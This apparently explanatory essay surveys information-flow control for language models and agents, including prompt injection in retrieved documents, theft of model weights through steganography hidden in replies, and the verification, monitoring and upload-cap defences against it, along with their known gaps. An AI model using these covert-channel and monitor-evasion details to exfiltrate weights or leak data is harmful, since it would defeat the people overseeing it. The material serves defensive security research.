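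A model can produce a predictable sentence that it never saw, so a match doesn't prove memorisation either. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore compares the probability of a training passage with that of similar text from outside the training data, and counts only passages above the resulting threshold. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences are memorised, depending on the model, the data and the method. Some memorised text is also missed by every extraction method, so an owner who fails to extract a document can't conclude that it is safe.

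### One expert for each domain

A stronger approach is to keep restricted data out of the weights that produce the answer. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, divide the training data into security domains, such as one per repository, and define noninterference for them. Let *a* be the set of domains a user may read, and let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that are identical in those domains. Writing *M*_D(*a*, *x*) for the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt *x*, the requirement is

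*M*_D(*a*, *x*) = *M*_D′(*a*, *x*) for every *x* and every such pair

In other words, changing the forbidden data must not change the answers, even slightly.

Training a separate model for every combination of permissions would satisfy this, but 50 domains have more than 10¹⁵ combinations. Tiwari and colleagues instead start from a model trained on public data and freeze its weights. For each domain, they add a small block of extra layers, called an expert, and train it only on that domain's data. When a request arrives, the server uses only the experts that the user's permissions allow.

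The server still has to choose the most useful of the permitted experts, and that choice can leak. An ordinary router learns from all the training data, so its preference between two permitted experts may depend on forbidden text. One of the secure replacements measures how similar the user's text is to each permitted domain, on a scale where 1 is identical, then adds 0.4 times the domain's share of the training samples. Suppose two permitted domains have similarities of 0.70 and 0.75 and hold 900 and 100 samples. Their scores are

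0.70 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.06

0.75 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.79

The first domain is chosen because it scores higher. If the shares also counted a forbidden domain with 9,000 samples, the scores would be 0.736 and 0.754, and the second domain would be chosen instead. The choice would then reveal something about the forbidden domain's size. Tiwari and colleagues avoid this by counting only permitted samples.

A faster version for very large numbers of domains sorts them beforehand into groups of similar ones. The grouping uses all the domains, including those a given user may not read, so a change in forbidden data could alter which permitted domains are grouped together and therefore which expert is chosen. This looks like a leak by the strict definition, though Tiwari and colleagues present the method as secure. The slower comparison avoids this problem and takes only about 0.16 seconds for 10,000 domains.

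The server runs the three best experts and averages their predictions, giving more weight to experts that assigned a higher probability to the text so far. With only two experts, probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 would give weights of 75% and 25%.

Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 50 Reddit forums and 79 code repositories. They measured accuracy by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. Compared with the public model, perplexity for a user who could read everything fell by 38% on Reddit and 44% to 62% on code. Ordinary training on all the data, with no protection, reduced it by 48% on Reddit and about 75% on code. For a user with access to only one forum, perplexity fell by 11.5% on average.

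The added delay was at most 1.9%, provided that three GPUs work in parallel, one for each expert. Merging the three experts' weights into one set would avoid the extra GPUs, but perplexity on Reddit then falls by 29% instead of 38%.

These were small models from the GPT-2 generation. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar design to models of up to 37 billion parameters. Each data owner trains an expert on its own premises alongside a frozen copy of a public expert, so that experts trained separately still work together. Adding experts for seven data sets, which stood in for private collections, improved average results on 31 tasks by 41% over the public model. The provider can withdraw an owner's data by deleting that owner's expert.

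Deletion is complete only if no other part of the model depends on that data. Shi and colleagues offer an optional step that tunes the router for all the experts together on public text, which each owner picks because it resembles their private text. The picks depend on private data, so a strict tracker would put every owner's label on the tuned router. A complete withdrawal therefore requires skipping that step or repeating it without the withdrawn owner's picks.

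### A limit for each record

Modular training suits a company with a few hundred projects. It suits a hospital with a million patients much less well, since each patient would need an expert. The usual alternative there is differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one record instead of shutting it out. Let *A* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, let *D* and *D′* be two data sets that differ in one record, and let *S* be any set of models that training might produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for all of these,

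P(*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The term δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions, and the examples below set it to zero. Engineers usually meet the condition by capping each record's effect on every training update and adding random noise.

If an attacker initially thinks it equally likely that Bob's record is in the data or not, then after seeing the model the attacker can be at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) sure that it is. This limit is 52% for an ε of 0.1, 73% for 1 and more than 99.9% for 8. Tiwari and colleagues call 8 a moderate setting and cite accuracy losses of 1% to 40% for GPT-2 at that level. The proven guarantee at 8 is weak, although the formula describes the worst case and a real attacker may learn far less.

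A label keeps all of a forbidden domain from Bob, but it doesn't stop a user with permission from extracting the whole domain. Differential privacy limits what every user can learn about a record, including users with permission to read it, but this protection weakens quickly for groups because the limit for *n* records is *n*ε. The smallest Reddit domains in Tiwari and colleagues' data held about 3,000 samples, so an ε of 0.1 per sample becomes 300 for a whole domain, which is practically no protection.

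Labels and differential privacy can work together. In FlexOlmo, an owner can train its own expert with differential privacy, so that even permitted users learn little about individual records. Tiwari and colleagues also propose a definition between noninterference and differential privacy, but leave the design of a system that meets it to future work. Under it, forbidden domains may change the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is zero, this is noninterference. The limit applies to each request separately, so a thousand requests with an ε of 0.01 each could add up to an ε of 10.

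### Filters that undo the protection

All these guarantees apply to the training procedure, but other programs handle the data before and after it. Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked deduplication, the removal of repeated items from training data. Developers deduplicate partly for privacy, because models are much more likely to memorise repeated text.

Suppose an attacker can add pictures to the training data and wants to know whether Bob's picture is in it. The attacker adds a copy of Bob's picture with a wrong description. If the developer deletes every item that has a duplicate, the planted copy disappears exactly when Bob's picture is there too. The attacker then checks whether the finished model learned the wrong description.

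Many filters also remove near-duplicates, and an attacker can use this to strengthen the signal. If pictures count as duplicates at a similarity of 0.9, the attacker can make 1,000 pictures that each have a similarity of 0.9 to Bob's but only 0.9², or 0.81, to one another. The filter keeps all 1,000 unless Bob's picture is in the data, in which case it deletes them all. Because one record now changes 1,000 others before training starts, a guarantee with an ε of 0.1 for one record weakens to an ε of 100. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that deduplicating before differentially private training can give worse privacy than differentially private training alone.

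They found similar dependencies in other components. A tokenizer built from private text can reveal rare words in that text. A filter that compares queries from different customers to detect attacks can reveal one customer's queries to another. They also worked out exactly when the training data of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, ended by probing the filter that stops it from repeating that data. An engineer who wants noninterference between domains therefore has to label these components too. A tokenizer built from all the domains together would carry all their labels, and so would every expert that uses it.

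### Keeping only the labels that mattered

Documents in a prompt are easier to control than training data, because the server can run the model again without them. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, use this to drop labels that an answer doesn't need. In Bob's case, their system would:

1. Run the model on both documents to get a first answer *y*.
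2. Work out how likely the model would be to give *y* if it had only the calendar.
3. If *y* is still nearly as likely, generate a new answer from the calendar alone and return that one with the calendar's label.

The second step compares perplexities. For a prompt *x*, documents *C* and the permitted subset *C′*, the test is

perplexity(*y* | *x*, *C′*) − perplexity(*y* | *x*, *C*) ≤ λ

Suppose the answer is two tokens, "December 24", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 with both documents. The perplexity is (0.9 × 0.8)^(−1/2), or about 1.18. If the probabilities without the memo are 0.88 and 0.8, the perplexity is about 1.19. The increase of 0.01 is well below a λ of 0.2, so all staff may read the new answer. If Bob asks about the merger instead, the probabilities without the memo might be 0.1 and 0.2. The perplexity then rises to 7.07, and the answer keeps the memo's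 label.

With only two possible labels, this takes one extra check and one extra answer. When every document has its own label, the number of combinations to check can grow exponentially. In a test with 14 such documents and 16,384 combinations, the search found exactly the right sets of documents for 86% of questions. Another test used pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles, with labels that recorded trustworthiness instead of secrecy. A 7-billion-parameter model removed the unnecessary label in 57% of the cases where this was possible, and a 70-billion-parameter model did so in 39%. Siddiqui and colleagues report a rate of at least 85% for an AI agent, but this is based on 20 conversations, of which the smaller model got 17 right. The results also depended heavily on λ, and its best value differed between tests.

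### What if the test is wrong?

An influence test is only an estimate, and an attacker could write a document to fool it. Siddiqui and colleagues address this in the third step, where the model generates a new answer without the forbidden documents, and the user receives only that answer. If the test is wrong and the memo did matter, Bob gets a worse answer, but the text contains nothing from the memo. This holds even if a document contains instructions meant to manipulate the model, because the server removes documents by label instead of asking the model to ignore them. An attacker can still add distracting documents that keep the label strict, which makes the system less useful.

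Their argument covers the text of the answer, but the choice of label can also leak information. Suppose a public statement denies that a merger is planned, and an agent posts its answers to all staff whenever the label permits. If the memo agrees with the statement, the first answer is "no", the public statement supports it, and the agent posts it. If the memo confirms the merger, the first answer is "yes", the test fails, and the agent posts nothing. Staff can then infer that the memo contradicts the statement. This is an implicit flow, like WebTax's fee, and it can carry up to one bit per answer with two labels, or 14 bits with 16,384 labels.

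The server can prevent this by fixing the label before it reads anything. Siddiqui and colleagues mention this option as a way to save work. If an answer is known in advance to be for all staff, the server can retrieve only documents that all staff may read and skip the test. The test is useful mainly when the recipient is not yet known, which is also when its choice of label can leak information.

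Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure influence in bits instead. They consider small random changes to the numbers that represent one part of the prompt and estimate how much the output would reveal about those changes. If the changes have variance τ in a single direction and the output responds with strength *a*, relative to its own randomness, the estimate is

½ log₂(1 + τ*a*²) bits

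This is 1 bit when τ*a*² is 3 and 2 bits when τ*a*² is 15. In the paper's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the hiring agent to recommend the applicant. The instruction scores 82 bits, while the employer's criteria score 27.

A computer-checked proof shows that the method does not underestimate the flow for small changes around one particular prompt, but the proof does not cover a change as large as replacing "the board approved the merger" with "the board rejected the merger". The method also leaves the original answer in place, so a secret stays in the text if the method misses its flow. It is a good detector, having found nearly all the harmful flows in its tests, but Siddiqui and colleagues' cruder test gives stronger protection because the system then generates a new answer.

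Tracing an answer to training data is even harder. One method, the influence function, estimates how much each training sample affected an output. Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, found that existing versions overestimate the influence of certain samples and so often identify the wrong source. Before the server could correct such a mistake by generating the answer again, it would have to retrain the model without the sample. In a modular model, it could switch off an expert instead.

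### Planning around the secret

An AI agent can also avoid label creep by keeping restricted text away from the model that makes its decisions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that does this. A planner that uses a language model decides which tools to call, such as one that reads a file or sends a message. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the conversation has so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

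Suppose Bob asks the system to send Carol a summary of the merger memo. The planner requests the memo and receives a name such as memo_0. It passes the name to a second, isolated model, which writes the summary but can't call any tools. FIDES stores the summary as summary_0 with the memo's label. Before the message goes out, ordinary program code checks that Carol is a permitted reader. The planner's conversation never acquires the memo's label, so the planner can still post the holiday dates afterwards.

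When the planner needs a fact from the hidden text to decide what to do, it can send the isolated model a query that restricts the form of the answer. FIDES adds that form to the label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among three options carries at most 1.6 bits. A policy can allow such answers and still block free text. The limit applies to each answer separately, so a planner that could send 100 yes-or-no queries could release up to 100 bits.

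Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks in which some documents contain hostile instructions. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack. When both used GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner subject to the same kind of checks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, it completed 16% more.

FIDES guarantees less than noninterference. It controls where data goes, but an observer who sees which tools the agent calls can infer something about the data from those decisions. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because full noninterference would essentially forbid the agent to do anything publicly visible after reading a secret. They also leave out timing and packet lengths, so the leaks in encrypted replies remain.

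CaMeL, another system from 2025, has its planner write a short program before the agent reads any untrusted data. CaMeL and FIDES both hide such data from the planner's model (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026). *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a security company's response to CaMeL, lists three ways its programs could still leak secrets. A loop that fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number reveals the number in the website's access log. If an error occurs only for some secrets, whether it occurred reveals something about the secret. A program's running time can also vary with the secret.

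For loops, they suggest a strict mode that blocks tool calls with lasting effects, or asks the user first, whenever a secret controls the number of repetitions. The agent can instead combine the repeated calls into one or cap their number. A loop that runs between 0 and 1,000 times can reveal about 10 bits, and a cap of 7 reduces this to 3 bits. For errors, they suggest returning success and failure in the same form and making both branches take equally long.

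*SPA* (2026) applies the position label from Fenton's machine to each step of an agent's plan. When a plan invites all staff to a party only if the memo confirms the merger, the invitation carries the memo's label even though its text doesn't mention the merger. The system can then send it only to Bob and Carol. This prevents the leak that FIDES allows, but it brings back some of the label creep that hiding the memo was meant to avoid.

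Newer systems extend label tracking to other kinds of agent. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), *SPIDES* labels the parts of a web page and checks those labels before the agent types or clicks. *SafeFlow* tracks labels through the messages and tool calls of several agents. A browser agent takes many more visible actions than one that only sends messages, and an observer can infer something about a secret from each click that depends on it.

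## How much of the weights can leave through ordinary answers?

Every answer depends on the weights, so releasing answers also releases some information about the weights. How much depends on who is collecting it. An outside customer gets only the model's normal answers, while an attacker who has taken over the inference server can read the weights directly and choose replies that encode them, piece by piece, for an accomplice with an ordinary account.

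### What the scores give away

Before a model chooses a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens and 16 bits per score, the full set of scores takes up 1.6 million bits, nearly 100,000 times as many as the chosen token. A service that returns scores along with the text therefore releases far more data than one that returns only text.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed what a customer could do with ordinary access to such a service. For under $20, they recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The final layer turns the model's internal state, a list of numbers *h*, into scores by multiplying it by a table *W* with one row per token:

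scores = *W* · *h*

The length of *h* is the model's width. Suppose the width is 2 and the vocabulary has four tokens:

    W  =   1    0
           0    1
           1    1
           2   −1

One prompt puts the model in the state (1, 2), which gives the scores 1, 2, 3 and 0. Another gives the state (3, 1) and the scores 3, 1, 4 and 5. A third gives the state (0, 5) and the scores 0, 5, 5 and −5. The customer sees only the scores, but can notice that the third list is three times the first minus the second. Any other list is also a combination of the first two, because the state has only two numbers.

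The rank of the score matrix is the number of lists that are not combinations of the others. With enough varied prompts, the rank equals the model's width. For babbage, it stops rising at 2,048, however many more prompts the customer sends. Carlini and colleagues found a width of 1,024 for ada and determined the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. They estimated that recovering that model's whole final layer would cost less than $2,000.

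The same lists reveal *W*, except for a choice of coordinates. For any invertible matrix *G*, the tables *W* and *W* · *G* can produce the same scores, since

*W* · *h* = (*W* · *G*) · (*G*⁻¹ · *h*)

The customer therefore learns the final layer only up to an unknown *G*. The method does not recover earlier layers, because the steps between them and the scores are not simple multiplications. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 8,000, the final layer has 800 million numbers, which is less than 1% of a model with 100 billion.

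A provider can close this route by withholding token probabilities, and by August 2026 several large providers returned few or none. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, note that Anthropic's interface has no field for them, that OpenAI did not list them among the features of GPT-5.6, and that Google had marked its controls for them as deprecated for Gemini 3. A customer can still estimate a probability by repeating a prompt and counting the answers, but this is slow. Estimating a probability of 10% to within about one percentage point, for one token at one position, takes about 900 answers.

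Customers can also use the answers to train their own model, which copies the original's behaviour but not its weights. This is called distillation. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, report that such copies typically perform significantly worse than the original. But distillation is hard to stop because it uses only answers the owner has chosen to release, so it can happen even when every label is correct and every server works as intended. As with the tax firm's fee per form, the owner has to rely on the price and on limits on how much one customer can collect.

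### A server that chooses its words

A hijacked server can use its replies as a covert channel. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. A server that used all 16.6 bits would send random tokens, and customers would notice the gibberish immediately.

Text that reads naturally can carry less hidden information than arbitrary text. Where several continuations would read equally well, the choice between them can convey information to an accomplice who knows what to look for. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking data this way is called steganography. Its capacity depends on how unpredictable the text is, which can be estimated by compressing the text. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, used a language model tuned to the topic to compress chatbot conversations to about 9% of the maximum, or roughly 1.5 bits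 per token.

A filter that looks only at the text can't close this channel. *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) restates a 2002 theorem that, if standard cryptography is secure, for any practical filter there is a way to hide messages in text so that the filter flags it hardly more often than honest text, although the hiding may be slow to compute. To do better, the defender has to know which token the server should have returned.

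### Rerunning a sample of the answers

That is possible because the randomness in a model's answers is not truly random. The software derives it from a starting number called the seed. In the method that vLLM uses, the seed determines an offset for each token, the software adds the offsets to the scores, and the highest total wins. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the":

| Token | Score | Offset from the seed | Total |
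|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| mat | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| roof | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Without the seed, "sofa" and "mat" look equally innocent. With it, an honest server has to return "mat".

Rinberg and colleagues propose a defence with three parts. The gateway logs every prompt and answer, along with the seed and model version. An isolated machine reruns a secret random sample of these requests with a trusted copy of the model. If the results differ too much from what the server sent, the security team investigates.

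The isolated machine checks each logged answer by running it through the model together with its prompt, as if both were a prompt, and gets the scores for every position in one pass. This processes 3 to 10 times as many tokens per second as generating the answer again. A mismatch at one position also doesn't spoil the comparison at later ones, because the machine scores each position using the preceding text the server actually sent.

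The sample can be small. If 1% of replies carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 replies has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. A service that sends 1,000 GB of text a day in 2-kilobyte replies sends 500 million replies a day, so 12,460 is about one in 40,000.

Honest servers don't reproduce every token, because rounding varies with the batch and the hardware. If "sofa" and "mat" had totals of 2.799 and 2.800, a tiny error could reverse their order. The checker therefore scores how easily such noise could explain each token. In the form that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues give, the score is

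log Φ(−Δ / (σ√2))

Here Δ is how far the returned token's total falls short of the winner's, σ is the assumed size of the noise, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *x*. If the server returns "sofa" from the table above, Δ is 0.5. With a σ of 1, the score is about −1.0, so noise would be a good explanation. With a σ of 0.1, the score is about −8.5, so noise would produce such a result only twice in 10,000 cases.

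### The theft as a game

To prove a limit that holds for any hiding method, Rinberg and colleagues define a game:

1. The attacker prepares an encoder to run inside the server and a decoder to run outside.
2. The game draws a random seed and a random string *X* of *n* bits, which stands for the weights.
3. The encoder sees both and writes a reply of ℓ tokens.
4. A checker, called the warden, examines the reply and the seed. If it flags the reply, the attacker loses.
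5. Otherwise, the decoder receives the reply and the seed and tries to state *X*. The attacker wins if every bit is right.

A warden is (α, ε)-secure if it flags honest replies with probability at most α, and if for every attacker

P(attacker wins) − 2⁻ⁿ ≤ ε

The term 2⁻ⁿ is the chance of guessing *X* blindly.

Their main theorem concerns a warden with a threshold of τ bits per token. It works out how likely an honest server with this seed would be to produce the reply, and flags the reply if that probability is below 2^(−ℓτ). Then

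ε ≤ (2^(ℓτ) − 1) / 2ⁿ

The proof is mostly counting. Every reply that passes has an honest probability of at least 2^(−ℓτ), and probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most 2^(ℓτ) different replies can pass. The decoder can therefore give at most 2^(ℓτ) different answers for 2ⁿ equally likely strings. A reply that passes thus carries at most τ bits per token. With a τ of 0.1, a reply of 500 tokens carries at most 50 bits, compared with 8,300 if the server could send any tokens.

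The theorem also gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, but that limit is useless in practice because it exceeds 100% for any τ below 16.6. The provider therefore has to measure the rate on real traffic.

The limit can be lower if the outside accomplice doesn't know the seed. Suppose rounding leaves two possible tokens at 2% of positions and only one everywhere else, which is close to what Rinberg and colleagues observed. An attacker with limited time to search for convenient replies can then send little more than 0.02 bits per token. Another theorem covers a stricter design, in which a trusted machine hands out the randomness one token at a time. With the same numbers, its printed formula gives 0.86 bits, which is weaker than the result it was meant to improve on, so a provider should not rely on it as it stands.

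### What remained on Qwen3-30B

The tests used 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. Instead of assuming a particular attack, Rinberg and colleagues counted how many tokens the checker would accept at each position. They sorted tokens into three classes:

- A token is safe if noise could easily explain it. If *m* tokens are safe at a position, the choice among them carries log₂ *m* bits, which is zero when there is only one.
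- A token is suspicious if noise is a poor explanation but the token is still near the top of the model's own ranking. With a cutoff at rank 8, it carries at most 3 bits.
- A token is dangerous if noise is a poor explanation and the token is also further down the ranking. It may carry all 16.6 bits.

On Qwen3-30B, an open mixture-of-experts model, the capacity left to an attacker was under 0.5% of the maximum, or about 0.08 bits per token. That makes theft at least 200 times slower.

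The paper gives the false-positive rate for this result as 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract and as 10⁻²% in the list of contributions. The second is right, because the plots of the results show the rate in percent. The checker therefore wrongly labels about one honest token in 10,000 as dangerous. The suspicious class may contain up to another 0.5% of honest tokens.

The limit holds for any way of hiding data in replies to these prompts, but an accomplice can choose other prompts. Some may produce more positions where rounding leaves several tokens possible, and Rinberg and colleagues say that nobody has measured how much an attacker could increase their number. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens weakened the results slightly. A provider could also reduce the noise itself with deterministic serving software such as Detent, which would close the channel if it left only one acceptable token at every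 position.

### From one day to 200

Rinberg and colleagues illustrate the slowdown with a 1,000 GB model and a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day. An attacker who could use every byte would need one day to extract the weights. An attacker who could use only 0.5% of that capacity would get 5 GB a day and need 200 days.

This calculation treats every byte of text as available for stolen data. Counting tokens is more realistic. At four characters per token, 1,000 GB of text is 250 billion tokens, which gives these times:

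| Replies the attacker can send | Bits per token | Stolen per day | Time for 1,000 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tokens at all | 16.6 | 519 GB | 2 days |
| Natural-looking text | about 1.5 | 47 GB | 21 days |
| Text that passes verification | 0.083 | 2.6 GB | 385 days |

Even without verification, an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to send natural-looking text, so verification slows that attacker's theft by a factor of about 18, not 200. All three rows apply to an accomplice who receives every reply the service sends. An accomplice who receives 0.2% of the traffic would need 500 times as long.

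### Adding up weak evidence

At a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, a day's sample of 12,460 honest replies with 500 tokens each would produce about 620 false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues let the provider decide how to combine the results for single tokens.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token, on four open models with streams of 250 replies. The alarm went off in 98% to 100% of honest streams. It also missed every stream from an attacker who didn't know the seed, because that attacker used only tokens the model ranked high, which count at worst as suspicious, never as dangerous.

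Their own detector looks at whole replies and accumulates evidence. Mismatches between nearly tied tokens are common on an honest server, while mismatches across a wide gap are rare. The detector first learns from trusted traffic how often an honest reply contains a mismatch of a given width. It then starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it after each reply by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if not, *q* is a cautious estimate of the honest rate, and λ sets the size of the step. Suppose *q* is 0.1 and λ is 5. A reply with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. On honest traffic, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. If an attack raises the rate of mismatches to one reply in two, the evidence typically passes 200 after 10 or 11 replies.

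The alarm goes off when the detector's running value reaches 200. By Ville's 1939 theorem, a value that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. With another 0.5% allowed for errors in learning the honest rate, the chance of any false alarm over the detector's lifetime is at most 1%. This bound holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving software stay like those in the trusted traffic.

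The detector caught every stream from the attacker who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. A stronger attacker, who knows the seed and deviates only where an honest server might, was harder to catch. On one model with 32 billion parameters, the detector always found a leak of 0.026 bits per token, usually within about 85 replies. On Qwen3-30B, it never found a leak of 0.030 bits per token within 250 replies, because honest servers produce more mismatches on that model, which makes the attacker's deviations harder to distinguish.

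At 0.03 bits per token, an attacker using all 250 billion daily tokens would need almost three years to steal 1,000 GB of weights. But a 256-bit cryptographic key would fit into about 17 replies of 500 tokens each, and another customer's 500-token prompt, compressed to 1.5 bits per token, would fit into about 50 such replies. Limiting the number of leaked bits therefore protects the weights, because they are so large, but does much less to protect customers' prompts.

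In these tests, the accomplice also needed the probabilities of the most likely tokens to read the hidden data. Withholding them blocks this method, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues expect that an attacker could leak data without them at a lower rate.

### What the provider has to trust

The theorem assumes that nothing leaves the server except the tokens. A hijacked server can break this assumption by delaying some tokens and not others to encode data. One bit of timing per token would carry 31 GB a day in the example above, 12 times as much as can still leak through the text with verification. A fixed sending schedule would close that channel, but the gateway has to enforce it because a hijacked server would ignore it. The gateway also has to pad the messages and block any reply that doesn't belong to a request.

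The logs have to match what customers received. If an attacker can log the model's real reply and send a different one, the check will find nothing. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing cryptographic fingerprints of every record on several independent systems so that later changes can be detected, but this doesn't help if a record was false when it was written. The logs also contain every customer's prompts and answers, which is awkward for a provider that promises not to keep them.

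*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) addresses a similar problem between two parties who don't trust each other's hardware. In its design, all traffic from the isolated computers passes through a device that belongs to the checking party and records only fingerprints of the encrypted traffic. The checking party picks outputs at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted them well. A provider could use the same arrangement internally, with a logging device that the people running the servers can't access.

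The verifier must be trustworthy and must not become another route for leaking weights. It can be much simpler than the inference server because it doesn't have to be fast. A provider can therefore run it in an enclave, or run several copies under separate teams. Since the verifier needs to report little more than a verdict, its outgoing connection needs very little bandwidth. The provider must also keep secret which replies it checks, or the attacker will leak weights only through the others.

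The seed needs the same protection. Rinberg and colleagues allow outside attackers to choose seeds in one place, but say in an appendix that no attacker may influence them. A provider should follow the appendix, because a server that could try 1,000 seeds and pick one could choose among up to 1,000 replies, each correct for its seed, and leak about 10 bits each time.

Speculative decoding complicates the check, and the tests did not include it. Some versions keep a draft token if the large model gives it a high enough probability, even if the large model would have produced a different one. The check must then accept more tokens at each position, so answers can carry more hidden data.

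### Capping the traffic

A cruder defence is to limit the total amount of data that leaves the building. If only 10 GB goes out, nobody has stolen more than 10 GB over the network, whatever method they used. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024) proposed this for inference servers. A cap protects model weights better than most secrets, such as emails or source code, because weights are very large files.

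The cap can't be lower than what customers need. The proposal relies on total outgoing data being about the same size as the weights, which its discussion describes as reasonably likely for a laboratory's most capable model. In the example of 1,000 GB a day, a cap set at normal traffic would still let a thief send out the whole model in a day. But the thief would have to hide the weights in replies to customers or send them in place of those replies. Verification limits how much can be hidden in replies, so the two defences work best together.

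Anthropic announced preliminary controls of this kind in May 2025. They limit the rate of traffic leaving the secure environments that hold its weights. Its security systems can also block a transfer that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. The company expected to lower the limits over time.

Anthropic's report on the same safeguards presents them as protection against non-state attackers. RAND, a US research institute, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal organisations and insiders. Level 4 covers routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 covers their top-priority operations. Anthropic's stated aim corresponds roughly to levels 1 to 3. A state might take over the machine that enforces the cap, so at levels 4 and 5 the cap is more convincing if it is built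 into hardware that no software can override.

A provider can lower the cap by compressing the answers. In tests, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues reduced mathematics answers to 3% or 4% of the maximum size by asking the model for a short rewrite and compressing it. Their most extreme method sends ten bits per answer. A small model outside the secure area drafts an answer and asks the large model inside ten yes-or-no questions about it, then uses the replies to revise the draft. If users asked 500 million questions a day, the large model would send out 0.6 GB a day, and 1,000 GB of weights would take more than four years to leave.

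Customers would lose most of the large model's value, though. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard problems, the small model corrected 7.9% of its wrong answers to problems the large model had got right. It corrected 6.5% when it answered its own questions instead of asking the large model. On competition mathematics, it did better by answering its own questions. The large model had also seen the correct solutions before it replied, so these results are optimistic.

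### Smaller weights

All these times depend on the size of the weights, which a thief can shrink before sending. The thief may accept a slightly damaged copy and repair it with further training. The game above excludes this because it treats the weights as a random string that nobody can compress.

Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models that originally used 16 bits per weight. MMLU is a broad knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%.

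| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost little when compressed about 14 times, which Brown and colleagues round up to 16. The larger one lost much more, but it also received only a twentieth of the repair training, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. They suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might be compressed 160 times. They base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, but did not test whether the compressed model still works.

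A 14-fold reduction would cut the 200 days in the earlier example to about two weeks. If the provider already serves the model at 4 bits per weight, the thief can achieve only a quarter of that reduction, but starts with a correspondingly smaller file.

Brown and colleagues also estimate how long a theft would take with a limited number of accounts:

days = *M* · *c* / (*E* · *N* · *s*)

*M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the number of bits each account receives per day, *N* the number of accounts and *s* the share of the output that can hide data. They assume 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits, 200,000 accounts and an *s* of 0.1. The last two are meant as upper limits. Without verification, the formula gives:

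| Each account receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day, the thief's chance of success is 0.999 raised to the number of days the theft takes. For text, 32-fold compression raises that chance from 0.25% to 83%, but it leaves only 0.5 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this extreme, but report that the compressed model still has nontrivial performance. Qwen2-1.5B had already lost about eight points on MMLU at 0.58 bits per weight, so the thief would probably get a noticeably weaker copy.

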